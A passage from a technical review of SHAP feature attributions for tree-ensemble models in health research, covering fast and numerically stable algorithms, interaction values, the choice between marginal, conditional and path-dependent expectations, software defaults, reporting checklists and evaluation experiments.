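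The drawback is the amount of computation. For each of n background people, the algorithm visits up to L leaves in each of T trees and credits up to D features at each leaf, which takes at most O(TLDn) steps in total. This is n/D times as many as the path-dependent method takes, or about 170 times as many for trees of depth 6 and 1,000 background people. Analysts can use a smaller background dataset, but then the attributions depend more on who happens to be in it. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) note in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that the path-dependent version is the most widely used in practice because it is efficient. Its efficiency has no bearing on which average suits a health study.

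### SHAP interaction values

A SHAP value mixes what a feature does alone with what it does in combination with others. In Model A, a cough raises the risk only in people with a fever, but cough's SHAP value of 30 gives no hint of this. Lundberg and colleagues therefore defined the *SHAP interaction value*, the part of a prediction assigned to a pair of features jointly. For features i and j it is

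Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The sum runs over the sets S that contain neither feature. The second bracket is the difference that feature j makes to the effect of revealing feature i. If the two features simply add up, it is zero. The 2 in the denominator divides the interaction equally, so Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ are the same and the whole interaction is their sum. What remains of the SHAP value is the *main effect*:

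Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ Φᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features j.

In Model A, S can only be the empty set, which has a weight of ½. For a person with both symptoms, the bracket is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, so the interaction value is 10. The main effect of each symptom is 30 − 10 = 20. The two main effects and the two halves of the interaction add up to 60, the difference between this person's prediction and the average.

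The same calculation for all four kinds of people shows what the split achieves:

| Person | Cough's SHAP value | Cough's main effect | Cough's half of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Cough only | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Fever only | −30 | −20 | −10 |
| Neither | −10 | −20 | 10 |

Cough's main effect depends only on whether the person has a cough, and the interaction accounts for the rest of cough's SHAP value. For example, Model B adds 10 for cough regardless of fever. For a person with both symptoms, this raises cough's main effect from 20 to 25 but leaves the interaction value at 10.

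Main effects are less cleanly separated from interactions when three features interact. Lundberg and colleagues describe the main effect as what is left "after all interaction effects have been removed", but this holds only for interactions between pairs. Suppose a model outputs 80 for people with fever, cough and fatigue and 0 for everyone else, and each symptom occurs independently in half the population. Revealing a cough first always adds 10 to the expected output. Yet cough's main effect is 8.3 for a person with all three symptoms and 11.7 for a person with cough and fever but no fatigue. The formula has no separate term for the three-way interaction, so some of it is included in the main effects. Boosted trees with three or more splits along a path can easily contain such interactions, so a main effect may still vary a little with the other features.

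To compute interaction values, Tree SHAP runs twice for each feature j, once treating j as known throughout and once treating it as unknown. Φᵢⱼ is half the difference between the two results for feature i. In Model A, fever contributes 80 − 40 = 40 when cough is known and 40 − 20 = 20 when it isn't, and half the difference is 10. Repeating this for all M features takes O(TMLD²) time, which again depends on the number of features. The output is also much larger. The 2019 mortality model has 79 features, which gives 3,081 pairs for every person.

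### Faster and more stable algorithms

Tree SHAP repeats a lot of work because it unwinds every feature separately at each leaf, even though neighbouring leaves share almost their whole path. Linear TreeShap (2022) avoids this repetition by writing the list of totals as a polynomial. Each feature on the path contributes a factor (zⱼ + oⱼy), and the coefficient of yᵏ in the product is the total for sets of size k. For the leaf worth 80, the polynomial is (½ + y)² = ¼ + y + y². To remove a feature, the algorithm divides the polynomial by that feature's factor.

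The algorithm adds the polynomials for the leaves below a split, padding the shorter ones with dummy features that have no effect, and then divides once for the whole group. This reduces the running time from O(TLD²) to O(TLD).

Linear TreeShap magnifies rounding errors. It stores each polynomial as its values at a set of points so that it can multiply and divide quickly, but it then has to convert these back to obtain the SHAP values. Li, Yu and Low (2026) calculated in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that this conversion can magnify small errors more than 100,000 times at a depth of 20, and that its sensitivity grows exponentially with depth. In their tests, Linear TreeShap's errors were up to 10¹⁵ times larger than those of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap.

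The original Tree SHAP has a milder form of the same problem. Wettenstein and colleagues trace it to rounding errors in large terms that should nearly cancel. In their most demanding test, the algorithm became unstable once trees were more than 32 levels deep.

Three algorithms from 2026 avoid the problem by replacing the sum over set sizes with an integral. Suppose every other feature on the path is known with probability p, independently of the rest. The average share of the walk that arrives at the leaf is then a product of terms (1 − p)zⱼ + p·oⱼ. Averaging over all values of p between 0 and 1 reproduces the Shapley weights exactly, so the leaf's contribution to feature i becomes

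c × (oᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ Π [(1 − p)zⱼ + p·oⱼ] dp

where the product covers the other features on the path. For fever in Model A, the integrand is ½ + ½p, its integral is ¾, and the result is 30 once more.

The integrand is a polynomial in p, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, can integrate it exactly from its values at a few well-chosen points. A path with m features needs m/2 points, rounded up. For Model A, a single point at p = ½ is enough. All the terms lie between 0 and 1, so there are no large numbers to cancel.

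TreeGrad-Shap uses as many points as the depth of the tree requires and runs in O(TLD) time. Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight points, so it runs in O(TL) time whatever the depth. Eight points give exact values for paths with up to 16 different features. Beyond that the result is an approximation, but Wettenstein and colleagues found no practical gain from more points, even in a model with 48 different features on one path. The remaining error was smaller than the rounding error in the software's single-precision output.

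In tests on 12 models, the new algorithm was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as Tree SHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.8. For a model with 1,000 trees up to 16 levels deep, trained on census records with 14 features, explaining the predictions for 1,000 people took 1.3 seconds instead of 7.8. Interaction values had larger speedups, from 3.8 to 58 times, because the new algorithm doesn't have to repeat the calculation for every feature in the dataset. Results on graphics processors were more mixed, and an older program was still faster at interactions in three of eleven comparisons.

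Quadrature-TreeSHAP has since replaced the original algorithm in XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. The `shap` package uses XGBoost to run path-dependent calculations for XGBoost models, so many analysts will switch to the new method by updating their software.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same integral to any model that is a sum of products, including trees and Cox models. The method also handles background datasets. Its computational complexity is O(pndq), where p is the number of products (one per leaf in a tree ensemble), n the number of background people, d the number of features and q the number of points. Users can set an error tolerance, and the program calculates beforehand how many points guarantee it. For a Cox model of brain tumour patients with 396,065 features, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ cut the time per patient from 311 seconds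 to 0.36.

They also timed several algorithms on random forests trained to classify text. The table below shows two of these forests. Its last column gives the largest gap between a prediction and the total that should equal it under local accuracy, across the four datasets whose forests were 100 levels deep.

| Algorithm | 100 trees, depth 20 | 300 trees, depth 100 | Largest gap at depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
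| Tree SHAP | 27.4 ms | 1,707 ms | about 10⁹ |
| Linear TreeShap | 6.8 ms | 87.4 ms | 10¹⁸⁶ or more |
| QuadraSHAP | 3.8 ms | 60.5 ms | 10⁻¹³ or less |

On a graphics processor, QuadraSHAP was faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 comparisons, by a factor of 5.5 on average. Mohammadi and colleagues credit this to better use of the hardware, since both programs evaluate essentially the same integral. The largest gains were for single trees with thousands of leaves. With 32 trees and 64 rows to explain at once, the two programs were about equally fast on data with 16 features, and Quadrature-TreeSHAP was faster on data with 100 features. These last two comparisons are probably the most relevant to cohort studies, which usually need to explain predictions from many trees for thousands of people.

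The enormous errors in the table are unlikely to have affected many published risk models, because boosted trees for health data tend to be shallow, like those in the 2018 mortality model. Random forests are more of a concern because their trees often grow until they run out of data to split. Analysts can check for errors by adding each person's attributions to the average prediction and comparing the total with the model's output. A large gap means the values are wrong, while a small gap is reassuring but doesn't prove that each value is right, because errors in two features can cancel out.

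## How to treat a feature as unknown

A tree ensemble needs a value for every feature to make a prediction, but the Shapley formula requires the ensemble's expected output when only some features are known. Analysts must therefore choose which values to average over for the unknown features. Three rules are in common use, and they can give three different sets of SHAP values for the same person when features are correlated.

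### The three rules

Let x_S be the explained person's values for the known features S, and let X_R be the remaining features of someone drawn at random from the population. The *marginal expectation* is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

It averages over everyone's values of the unknown features and ignores what is known. The *conditional expectation* is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The conditional rule averages only over people who share the known values. If a man's age is known to be 70 and his blood pressure is unknown, the conditional rule fills in blood pressures from other 70-year-olds, while the marginal rule uses people of all ages.

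The *path-dependent expectation* comes from the walk down each tree described earlier, which follows the person's own branch at a split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown one, which sends n_L of the n training cases to the left and n_R to the right, it is

v(S) = (n_L/n) × v_L(S) + (n_R/n) × v_R(S)

where v_L and v_R are the same quantity for the two branches.

We can see the difference with Model A, which outputs 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the symptoms now tend to occur together. Of every 100 people, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only a fever and 10 have only a cough, so the average output is 32.

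The rules disagree about what to expect from someone with a cough whose temperature is unknown. Half the population has a fever, so the marginal rule gives 40. Among the 50 people with a cough, 40 have a fever, so the conditional rule gives 64. The path-dependent answer varies with the tree. If the tree splits on fever first, half the training data goes each way at that split, and the result is 40. If it splits on cough first, the walk enters the branch for people with a cough, where 80% have a fever, and the result is 64. The SHAP values follow from these numbers:

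| Rule | Fever, person with both | Cough, person with both | Fever, person with cough only | Cough, person with cough only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 24 | 24 | −36 | 4 |
| Conditional | 24 | 24 | −48 | 16 |
| Path-dependent, fever split first | 36 | 12 | −36 | 4 |
| Path-dependent, cough split first | 12 | 36 | −48 | 16 |

Model A treats the two symptoms identically, but for a person with both, the path-dependent rule gives three times as much credit to the symptom at the top of the tree as to the other. Splitting on either symptom first reduces the error equally, so their order is arbitrary.

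Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, trace the problem to a hidden assumption of independence. The share of data in each branch depends on the splits higher up the path, but not on known features that the tree has not yet reached. They instead train small models at each split to predict the branch from the known features. With three related features at each split, this requires eight extra models per split, which is practical for a single shallow tree but not for 7,000 trees.

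### A feature that the model ignores

The dispute between the marginal and conditional rules is clearest in an example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always have the same value. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it never uses x₂. For a person with the value 1 on both, the expected outputs and SHAP values are:

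| Rule | Neither known | Only x₁ known | Only x₂ known | Both known | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Under the conditional rule, learning x₂ reveals x₁ and therefore the output. The SHAP value of x₂ is ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼, although changing x₂ would never change the prediction. Missingness still holds because it concerns the value function v, not the model f, and x₂ does change v.

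Features don't have to be exact copies for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional SHAP values for a linear model f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The value of x₁ is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

Suppose that x₁ is body mass index, x₂ is waist circumference, and the model uses only waist circumference, with β₂ = 1. If the correlation between the two is 0.8, then for a person one standard deviation above average on both, the conditional rule assigns 0.6 to waist circumference and 0.4 to body mass index. The marginal rule assigns 1 to waist circumference and 0 to body mass index.

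Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation in 2017. Because the conditional expectation was hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal expectation, assuming that the features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right definition, and that researchers who were working on better estimates of the conditional expectation were making SHAP worse.

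### Intervening on the inputs of a model

Their argument relies on a distinction between a person's real characteristics and the numbers entered into the model. The two are normally the same, but an analyst can enter a blood pressure of 120 for a patient whose pressure is 160, and the model will return a prediction for 120. In this sense the inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations between blood pressure, age and disease in the patient.

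Now suppose that the analyst sets the inputs in S to the explained person's values and leaves the others alone. The others keep their usual joint distribution, because typing a number into one field does not affect the rest. In Pearl's notation, the average output is

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation, which is why many people call it "interventional". It requires only the causal knowledge that the inputs determine the output. Janzing and colleagues note in a footnote that Y here is the algorithm's output, not anything in the outside world.

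The label "interventional" is misleading in epidemiology, where an intervention usually means a drug, a diet or a policy. In the earlier example of yellow fingers and lung cancer, changing the entry from "yellow" to "clean" lowers the tree's prediction by 7.4 percentage points. The edit does cause the output to change, but cleaning the person's fingers would not lower their risk of lung cancer.

Even when a feature is a real cause of the outcome, changing it in the model's input can have a different effect from changing it in a person. Drinking less may lower someone's blood pressure. Changing the alcohol value in the input doesn't change the blood pressure value, so the marginal rule leaves out any benefit that comes through lower blood pressure.

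The marginal expectation does estimate a real effect in one special case. Janzing and colleagues draw a graph in which three features each affect the outcome but not each other, and a hidden common cause makes the features correlated but affects the outcome only through them. If a model correctly predicts the average outcome for every combination of the features, averaging its predictions over two of them gives the effect of setting the third in the real world. This result depends on the graph being correct, which the SHAP calculation does not test.

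Specialists also blur the distinction. In *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, Bénard (2025) credits Janzing and colleagues with showing that marginal SHAP gives the causal effects of the inputs on Y under mild assumptions. But Y in Bénard's notation is the outcome in the data, not the model's output. The documentation for SHAP, the main software package, says its marginal option handles dependent features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference". A medical researcher could easily take this to mean that the software has adjusted for confounding.

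### Impossible people

A serious drawback of the marginal rule is that it runs the model on people who could not exist. In Rozenfeld's example, a dataset records age and whether each person has a driving licence, and the rule creates drivers under 16 by combining one person's age with another's licence. Kumar and colleagues consider a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. If the analyst fixes the first two and fills in the product from other people, almost every combination is arithmetically impossible. A health model that includes height, weight and body mass index has the same problem.

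The training data contain no such people, so the model's predictions for them may be arbitrary, but these predictions still enter the SHAP values. In a variation on the duplicate-feature example, suppose the model is x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂). The two features are always equal, so everyone in the population gets the same prediction as before. But the model predicts 11 for the impossible person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and −10 for the one with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. For a real person with the value 1 on both features, the marginal SHAP values are now 5.5 and −5, even though every prediction in the population is 0 or 1. The conditional values are still ¼ each.

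A single tree can't produce outputs this extreme, because each leaf contains at least one person from the training data. An ensemble is less protected, because an impossible person may reach a combination of leaves that no real person reaches. Model builders can also exploit this weakness deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but not on the artificial combinations of feature values used for the explanation, so the explanations looked fair.

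Supporters of the conditional rule also value its ability to give credit to features the model doesn't use. A lender's model may leave out race but use neighbourhood, which can stand in for it. The marginal rule gives race an attribution of zero, while the conditional rule can show that race predicts the model's decisions. According to Zhou and colleagues, Frye and colleagues similarly warn that marginal averaging can hide a model's implicit dependence on sensitive features.

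However, the conditional rule is hard to apply. With d features, there are 2^d sets S, and each may need its own conditional distribution. In a cohort of 10,000 people, few if any will match a given person on age, blood pressure, cholesterol and weight at once, so the analyst has to model how the features relate to each other. Researchers have tried either assuming a multivariate normal distribution or training a separate model to generate realistic people. With both approaches, errors in the model of the features affect the explanation of the prediction model.

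The answer also depends on whether the analyst includes duplicate features, as with the two thermometers earlier. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers if only one included a neutral feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

Rozenfeld makes a more fundamental objection, that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation. For two correlated features, the conditional SHAP values are the average of two sets of Shapley values, one using a causal graph in which x₁ affects x₂ and the other using one in which x₂ affects x₁. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule is "fundamentally flawed", while the marginal rule's problems are mostly practical.

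The algebra is correct, because two features can be revealed in two orders and each graph corresponds to one of them, so the average has to match. But the conclusion is too strong, because a conditional expectation describes what one can predict from partial information, and yellow fingers are evidence of a higher risk of lung cancer. The argument is a good reason not to read conditional SHAP values as effects, but it does not make them wrong as a summary of information. Impossible inputs are also more than a practical problem, since no amount of extra data can establish what a model should output for a 12-year-old with a driving licence.

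### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee proposed a compromise in 2020, which Rozenfeld summarises. Under it, the marginal rule suits someone who wants to know how a particular model uses its inputs ("true to the model"), and the conditional rule suits someone who wants to learn about relationships in the population ("true to the data").

The proposal fits health research fairly well. A hospital checking whether its risk score relies on a faulty laboratory test should use the marginal rule, because a test the model ignores should get zero. An epidemiologist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease might prefer the conditional rule, which would not give all the credit to waist circumference just because the trees split on it instead of body mass index. But the phrase "true to the data" is too strong. Both rules average the model's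 predictions, so if the model is inaccurate, the conditional values will describe the population inaccurately too.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using marginal values by default for tabular data and discussing conditional values when the correlation between features is structural, for example when the researchers calculated one column from another. Analysts can also group closely related features, such as body mass index and waist circumference, and give the group a single attribution. This avoids dividing credit between the features, but the analyst has to decide which ones belong together.

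### Same predictions, different trees

The path-dependent rule matches neither option in this proposal. Like the marginal rule, it gives zero to any feature that no tree splits on. But its values depend on how the trees are arranged, so two ensembles that make the same predictions can produce different values for the same feature.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, demonstrate this with a model of two features that each range from −1 to 1. The model outputs 2.03 if X₂ is negative. If X₂ is positive, it outputs 1 when X₁ is negative and 2 when X₁ is positive. The population is distributed as follows:

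| | X₁ negative | X₁ positive |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ positive | 27% (output 1) | 39% (output 2) |
| X₂ negative | 33% (output 2.03) | 1% (output 2.03) |

One tree splits on X₂ and then on X₁, and the other splits on X₁ and then on X₂. They compute the same function. The average output is 1.740, so for the 27% of people in the upper left of the table, the attributions have to add up to −0.740. Working through the rules with these settings gives:

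| Rule | SHAP value of X₁ | SHAP value of X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, X₂ split first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, X₁ split first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

Ranked by absolute SHAP value, X₁ is the more important feature in one tree and X₂ in the other. (Filom and colleagues rank by signed value, which reverses the ranking in each tree, so the trees still disagree.) Training could plausibly produce either tree. The outputs have a variance of 0.203, which falls to 0.160 if the first split is on X₂ and to 0.158 if it is on X₁. Slightly different training data could therefore reverse the order of the splits, and with it the ranking of the features for more than a quarter of the population.

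Collecting more data would not solve the problem. Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent expectation does not in general approach either the marginal or the conditional one as the dataset grows. An ensemble may reduce the effect if some of its trees split in one order and some in the other, but the two may not balance.

Filom and colleagues found a way to apply the marginal rule without losing speed for models made with CatBoost, a boosting program that uses the same split across each level of a tree. Their algorithm calculates marginal values from counts of the training data in each leaf and stores them in a table, so explaining a new person's prediction does not require a background dataset.

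### What the software does by default

In current versions of SHAP, the tree explainer uses the marginal expectation if the analyst supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent expectation otherwise. It has no setting for the conditional expectation. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.47 introduced this automatic choice in March 2025, and the latest version is 0.52, from May 2026. The documentation recommends a background dataset of 100 to 1,000 people.

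Two research groups can therefore both use the default settings but get SHAP values with different meanings, because one supplies only the model and the other also supplies the training data. The default has also changed from the path-dependent rule in the 2019 software to the marginal rule, which Filom and colleagues found to be the default in 2023. If a paper reports only "SHAP with default settings", readers may not be able to tell which rule was used.

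The scale of the results sometimes indicates which rule a study used. SHAP can convert a boosted classifier's output from log odds to probability only under the marginal rule, so a study that used this option must have supplied a background dataset. Other packages have their own defaults; shapiq, which specialises in interactions, uses the path-dependent rule unless the analyst chooses otherwise.

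### A decomposition that respects correlation

Bénard's 2025 paper takes a different approach from all three rules. It splits the model into a constant, a function of each feature and a function of each combination of features:

f(x) = η₀ + Σ ηᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ ηᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Many sets of functions could add up to the same model. The *Hoeffding decomposition* picks out one set by placing a condition on the functions' averages. For example, the interaction between fever and cough must average zero among people with a fever and among people without one, and likewise for cough. Anything that a single feature could account for therefore goes into that feature's main effect. Hoeffding introduced the decomposition for independent features in 1948, and Stone and Hooker later extended it to correlated ones.

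In Model A with correlated symptoms, the constant is 32. Each symptom has a main effect of 20 when present and −20 when absent. The interaction is 8 for people with both symptoms or neither, and −32 for people with only one. Among the 50 people with a fever, 40 have an interaction of 8 and 10 have −32, so the average is zero, as required. For a person with both symptoms, the terms add up to 32 + 20 + 20 + 8 = 80. The calculation depends on the frequencies of the four groups, but not on the order of the splits or a choice between marginal and conditional averaging.

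The decomposition was hard to estimate from real data. Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, estimates it for each tree separately by dividing the data into cells at the tree's cut-offs and solving a least-squares problem. By default, it includes only pairwise interactions. Like the marginal rule, it gives zero to features that a tree doesn't use. Computing time grows linearly with the number of people but can grow exponentially with tree depth, so the method is best suited to shallow boosted trees.

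Bénard tested it on simulated data with six features, each pair with a correlation of ½. The outcome was sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ plus noise, so x₅ and x₆ had no effect. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated terms for a boosted model with 100 trees trained on 5,000 cases. The last three columns compare Tree SHAP's output, separated into main effects and interactions, with three theoretical targets.

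| Term | TreeHFD against Hoeffding | Tree SHAP against Hoeffding | Tree SHAP against marginal | Tree SHAP against conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x₁ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Main effect of x₂ | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Main effect of x₅ | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Interaction of x₁ and x₂ | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

For most terms, Tree SHAP was closer to the Hoeffding decomposition than to either of the quantities people usually take it to estimate. Bénard considers this a partial defence of the method, since it links the path-dependent values to something well defined. The link is only empirical, though, and for several terms Tree SHAP's errors were many times those of TreeHFD.

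On nine public datasets, TreeHFD reproduced the boosted models' predictions with an error of at most 3% of their variance. Its interactions were also almost uncorrelated with the main effects of the same features. The largest such correlation was 0.07 for TreeHFD and 0.18 for Tree SHAP in a Parkinson's disease dataset with 5,875 rows, and 0.03 and 0.43 respectively in a nutrition dataset. Tree SHAP's main effects also varied more between people with similar values, which is a drawback when using them to explain one patient's prediction.

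TreeHFD only partly solves the problem of impossible people. The original theorem assumes that every combination of feature values can occur. Bénard relaxes this for trees, but some cells may still be empty, and the software fills each one with the value from the largest neighbouring cell that has data. Like SHAP values, the results describe the model, so they have the same limits as evidence about causes.

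### Naming the value function

Sarpong and Commey argue that a Shapley value reported without its value function is underdetermined. In their 2026 paper, they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They ask researchers to state the value function (item 4) and the background dataset, including the number of cases drawn from it (item 3). Other items cover the scale of the output, how the researchers grouped the features, and the method's known weaknesses in the study's setting.

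Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for an imaginary credit model with 14 features to show how little space it takes. The example uses marginal SHAP values, with 1,000 training cases as the background. Under weaknesses, they report a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. A cohort study could do the same for blood pressure and age in two sentences. The checklist is their proposal, not an agreed standard.

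The checklist lists the marginal expectation, a version of it with a single reference case, and the conditional expectation, but leaves the path-dependent expectation under "other". Authors who use the path-dependent expectation would need to name it and provide the trained trees, including the number of training cases in each branch. Other researchers could not reproduce the results without them, because two models with identical predictions can have different path-dependent values.

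## Experiments on whether attributions describe the model

Stating the value function makes clear what SHAP values are meant to measure, but it is hard to test whether they describe the model well because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, there is no ground-truth attribution to compare them with. Researchers have used substitutes, such as people's intuitions or the change in a prediction when they hide some features.

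### Asking people to divide the credit

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues showed the tree for Model A to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told the participants that a person with both fever and cough had a disease risk of 80, up from 20, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer gave each symptom 30 points, as SHAP does. A smaller group gave more to fever, which the tree splits on first, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

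A year later, Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to explain a "sickness score" from four small models. Fever and cough each added 2 points, and in three of the models their combination also affected the score. In one of these, having both symptoms added another 6 points. Headache never affected the score. For each model, participants explained the score of someone with only a headache, someone with a headache and a cough, and someone with all three symptoms. Every method based on Shapley values matched the participants' consensus in all 12 scenarios, while the Saabas method differed in several.

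The scenarios were easier than that result suggests. A person with only a headache scores 0, so there is nothing to divide. For a person with a headache and a cough, all the credit has to go to the cough. For a person with all three symptoms, fever and cough play identical parts in every model, so an equal split is the obvious answer. Any rule would pass if its attributions summed to the correct total, gave nothing to useless features and treated identical features alike. Both studies also asked people to divide a total, which assumes that an interaction can be divided. Agreement with intuition on such small models is reassuring but doesn't make an attribution correct.

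### Hiding features and rerunning the model

In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues also tested attributions on a model that predicted the sentiment of tweets about airlines on a scale from −1 to 1. The model had 50 boosted trees, trained on 11,712 tweets, and its 1,686 features recorded the words in each tweet. For each of 2,928 other tweets, they used five attribution methods to pick the feature that had lowered the prediction most. They then replaced that feature's value with its value in a random training tweet and ran the model again. Replacing the value of a well-chosen feature should raise the prediction, and the total rise was largest for SHAP.

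Three of the five methods were global, so they had to pick the same word for every tweet ("thank" for gain and permutation importance, "to" for split count). That left the Saabas method as SHAP's only serious competitor. The test also changed one feature and kept all the others, which matches only the last step of the Shapley calculation, when every other feature is known. A method that replaced each word in turn and chose the one with the largest average rise would win by design. The experiment is good evidence that SHAP finds features that matter to the model, but it doesn't test whether SHAP gives each feature the right share of the credit.

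The 2019 benchmark was much broader. Lundberg and colleagues compared eight methods on 21 metrics, using three types of model and three datasets (the kidney data and two synthetic ones). Eighteen of the metrics involved hiding features. In the "keep positive" version, the program keeps the features with the largest positive attributions, hides the rest and records the model's output. It does this for 11 different fractions of the features, and a better explanation should give higher outputs. The other versions come from three choices:

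- keeping the top features or removing them
- ranking features by positive, negative or absolute attribution
- replacing hidden values with the average, with values from random training cases, or with estimates based on the features' correlations

The last three metrics were running time, local accuracy and consistency. Tree SHAP had the best overall performance on all three datasets.

However, the method's inventors also designed the metrics. Two of the metrics measure properties that SHAP has by definition, and the consistency scores came from theory, not from an experiment. Choosing how to hide features means choosing a value function, so a method that averages in the same way as the metric has an advantage. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation-based version favors methods that give credit to correlated features. Their chart rescales each metric to run from the worst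 method to the best, which makes small differences look as large as big ones.

### Grouping people, and a newer evaluation

A model can predict the same outcome for different people for different reasons. To group people by these reasons, Lundberg and colleagues took 2,000 people from a US census dataset and clustered them by their SHAP values from a model that predicts who earns at least $50,000 a year. SHAP values all share the same units, so clustering on them avoids comparing years of age with dollars. They then merged the groups step by step and measured how much of the variation in the model's output the remaining groups explained. Groups based on SHAP values explained more than groups based on Saabas values. The advantage was larger in a second dataset, where the model predicted cognitive scores in Alzheimer's disease from gene activity.

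This measure has a serious weakness, which is that a method can score extremely well without explaining the predictions. If a method assigned the whole gap between each prediction and the average to one arbitrary feature, it would get such a score because clustering on its attributions would sort people purely by predicted outcome.

The same problem affects a common measure in newer evaluations. *Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on four public health datasets, applying both to the same type of random forest. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around one person. The paper's fidelity score is 1 minus the average gap between the forest's predicted probability and the probability reconstructed from the explanation. The paper also measured how far the two methods agreed on how to rank the most important features, where 1 is perfect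 agreement and 0 is none.

| Dataset | Forest's accuracy | SHAP fidelity | LIME fidelity | SHAP–LIME agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 98.5% | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.46 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 67.9% | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer | 97.1% | 1.000 | 0.883 | 0.16 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 99.4% | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.66 |

Qureshi and colleagues warn that SHAP's perfect scores are expected from local accuracy and don't show that it outperformed LIME. The arbitrary method above would also score 1.000. Fidelity also doesn't depend on how accurate the model is. SHAP reproduced the retinopathy forest's output exactly, even though the forest was wrong about a third of the time.

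Qureshi and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each person's data and recalculated the explanations. Depending on the dataset, the total change in the attributions averaged between 0.0002 and 0.013 for SHAP and between 0.042 and 0.067 for LIME. This is an advantage for SHAP, but the test was undemanding. A tree usually splits a feature coded 0 or 1 at 0.5, so noise this small would almost never send anyone down a different branch. They caution that the result doesn't establish stability under clinically meaningful differences between patients.

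### An accurate explanation of a misleading model

In the simulation mentioned earlier, Lundberg and colleagues kept the real health records from their mortality dataset but replaced the outcome with a simulated probability that depended only on age and body mass index (BMI), so they knew in advance which features determined the outcome. Age contributed between −2 and 2 to the log odds, and BMI between −1 and 1. Across 11 versions of the data, they changed the contribution of BMI from linear to U-shaped. They then trained a linear model and boosted trees on all the features and added up the absolute SHAP values of every feature except age and BMI.

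The trees' attributions went only to age and BMI in all 11 versions. The linear model was more accurate when the relationship was close to a straight line. As the curve became stronger, the linear model relied more on irrelevant features. It couldn't represent a U shape, but some of these features happened to be related to BMI in a non-linear way, so using them slightly improved its accuracy.

The linear model did use the irrelevant features, so the error did not come from the SHAP values. The experiment therefore tests the choice of model more than the attribution method. It also favored the trees, because the models were trained on exact probabilities. A cohort study records only whether each person fell ill, and trees can fit chance patterns in those outcomes.

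### How much rankings change when researchers refit the model

Two equally accurate models can rely on different features, and SHAP may describe both correctly. This is a problem for a study that reports the feature ranking from only one of them.

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, trained a cancer classifier on three different splits of the same genetic dataset. All three models classified the test cases perfectly, but their top three genes differed. The researchers also simulated 600 people with 1,000 features, only ten of which were related to the outcome. In a single boosted model, four of the ten took the top four places, but the feature with the strongest true signal had a SHAP importance of zero. When the researchers refitted the model to 1,000 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the same people) and combined the results, that feature ranked first. The simulation generated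 the features independently within each outcome group, so near-duplicate features can't explain the zero, but a model can miss a strong signal when there are more features than people.

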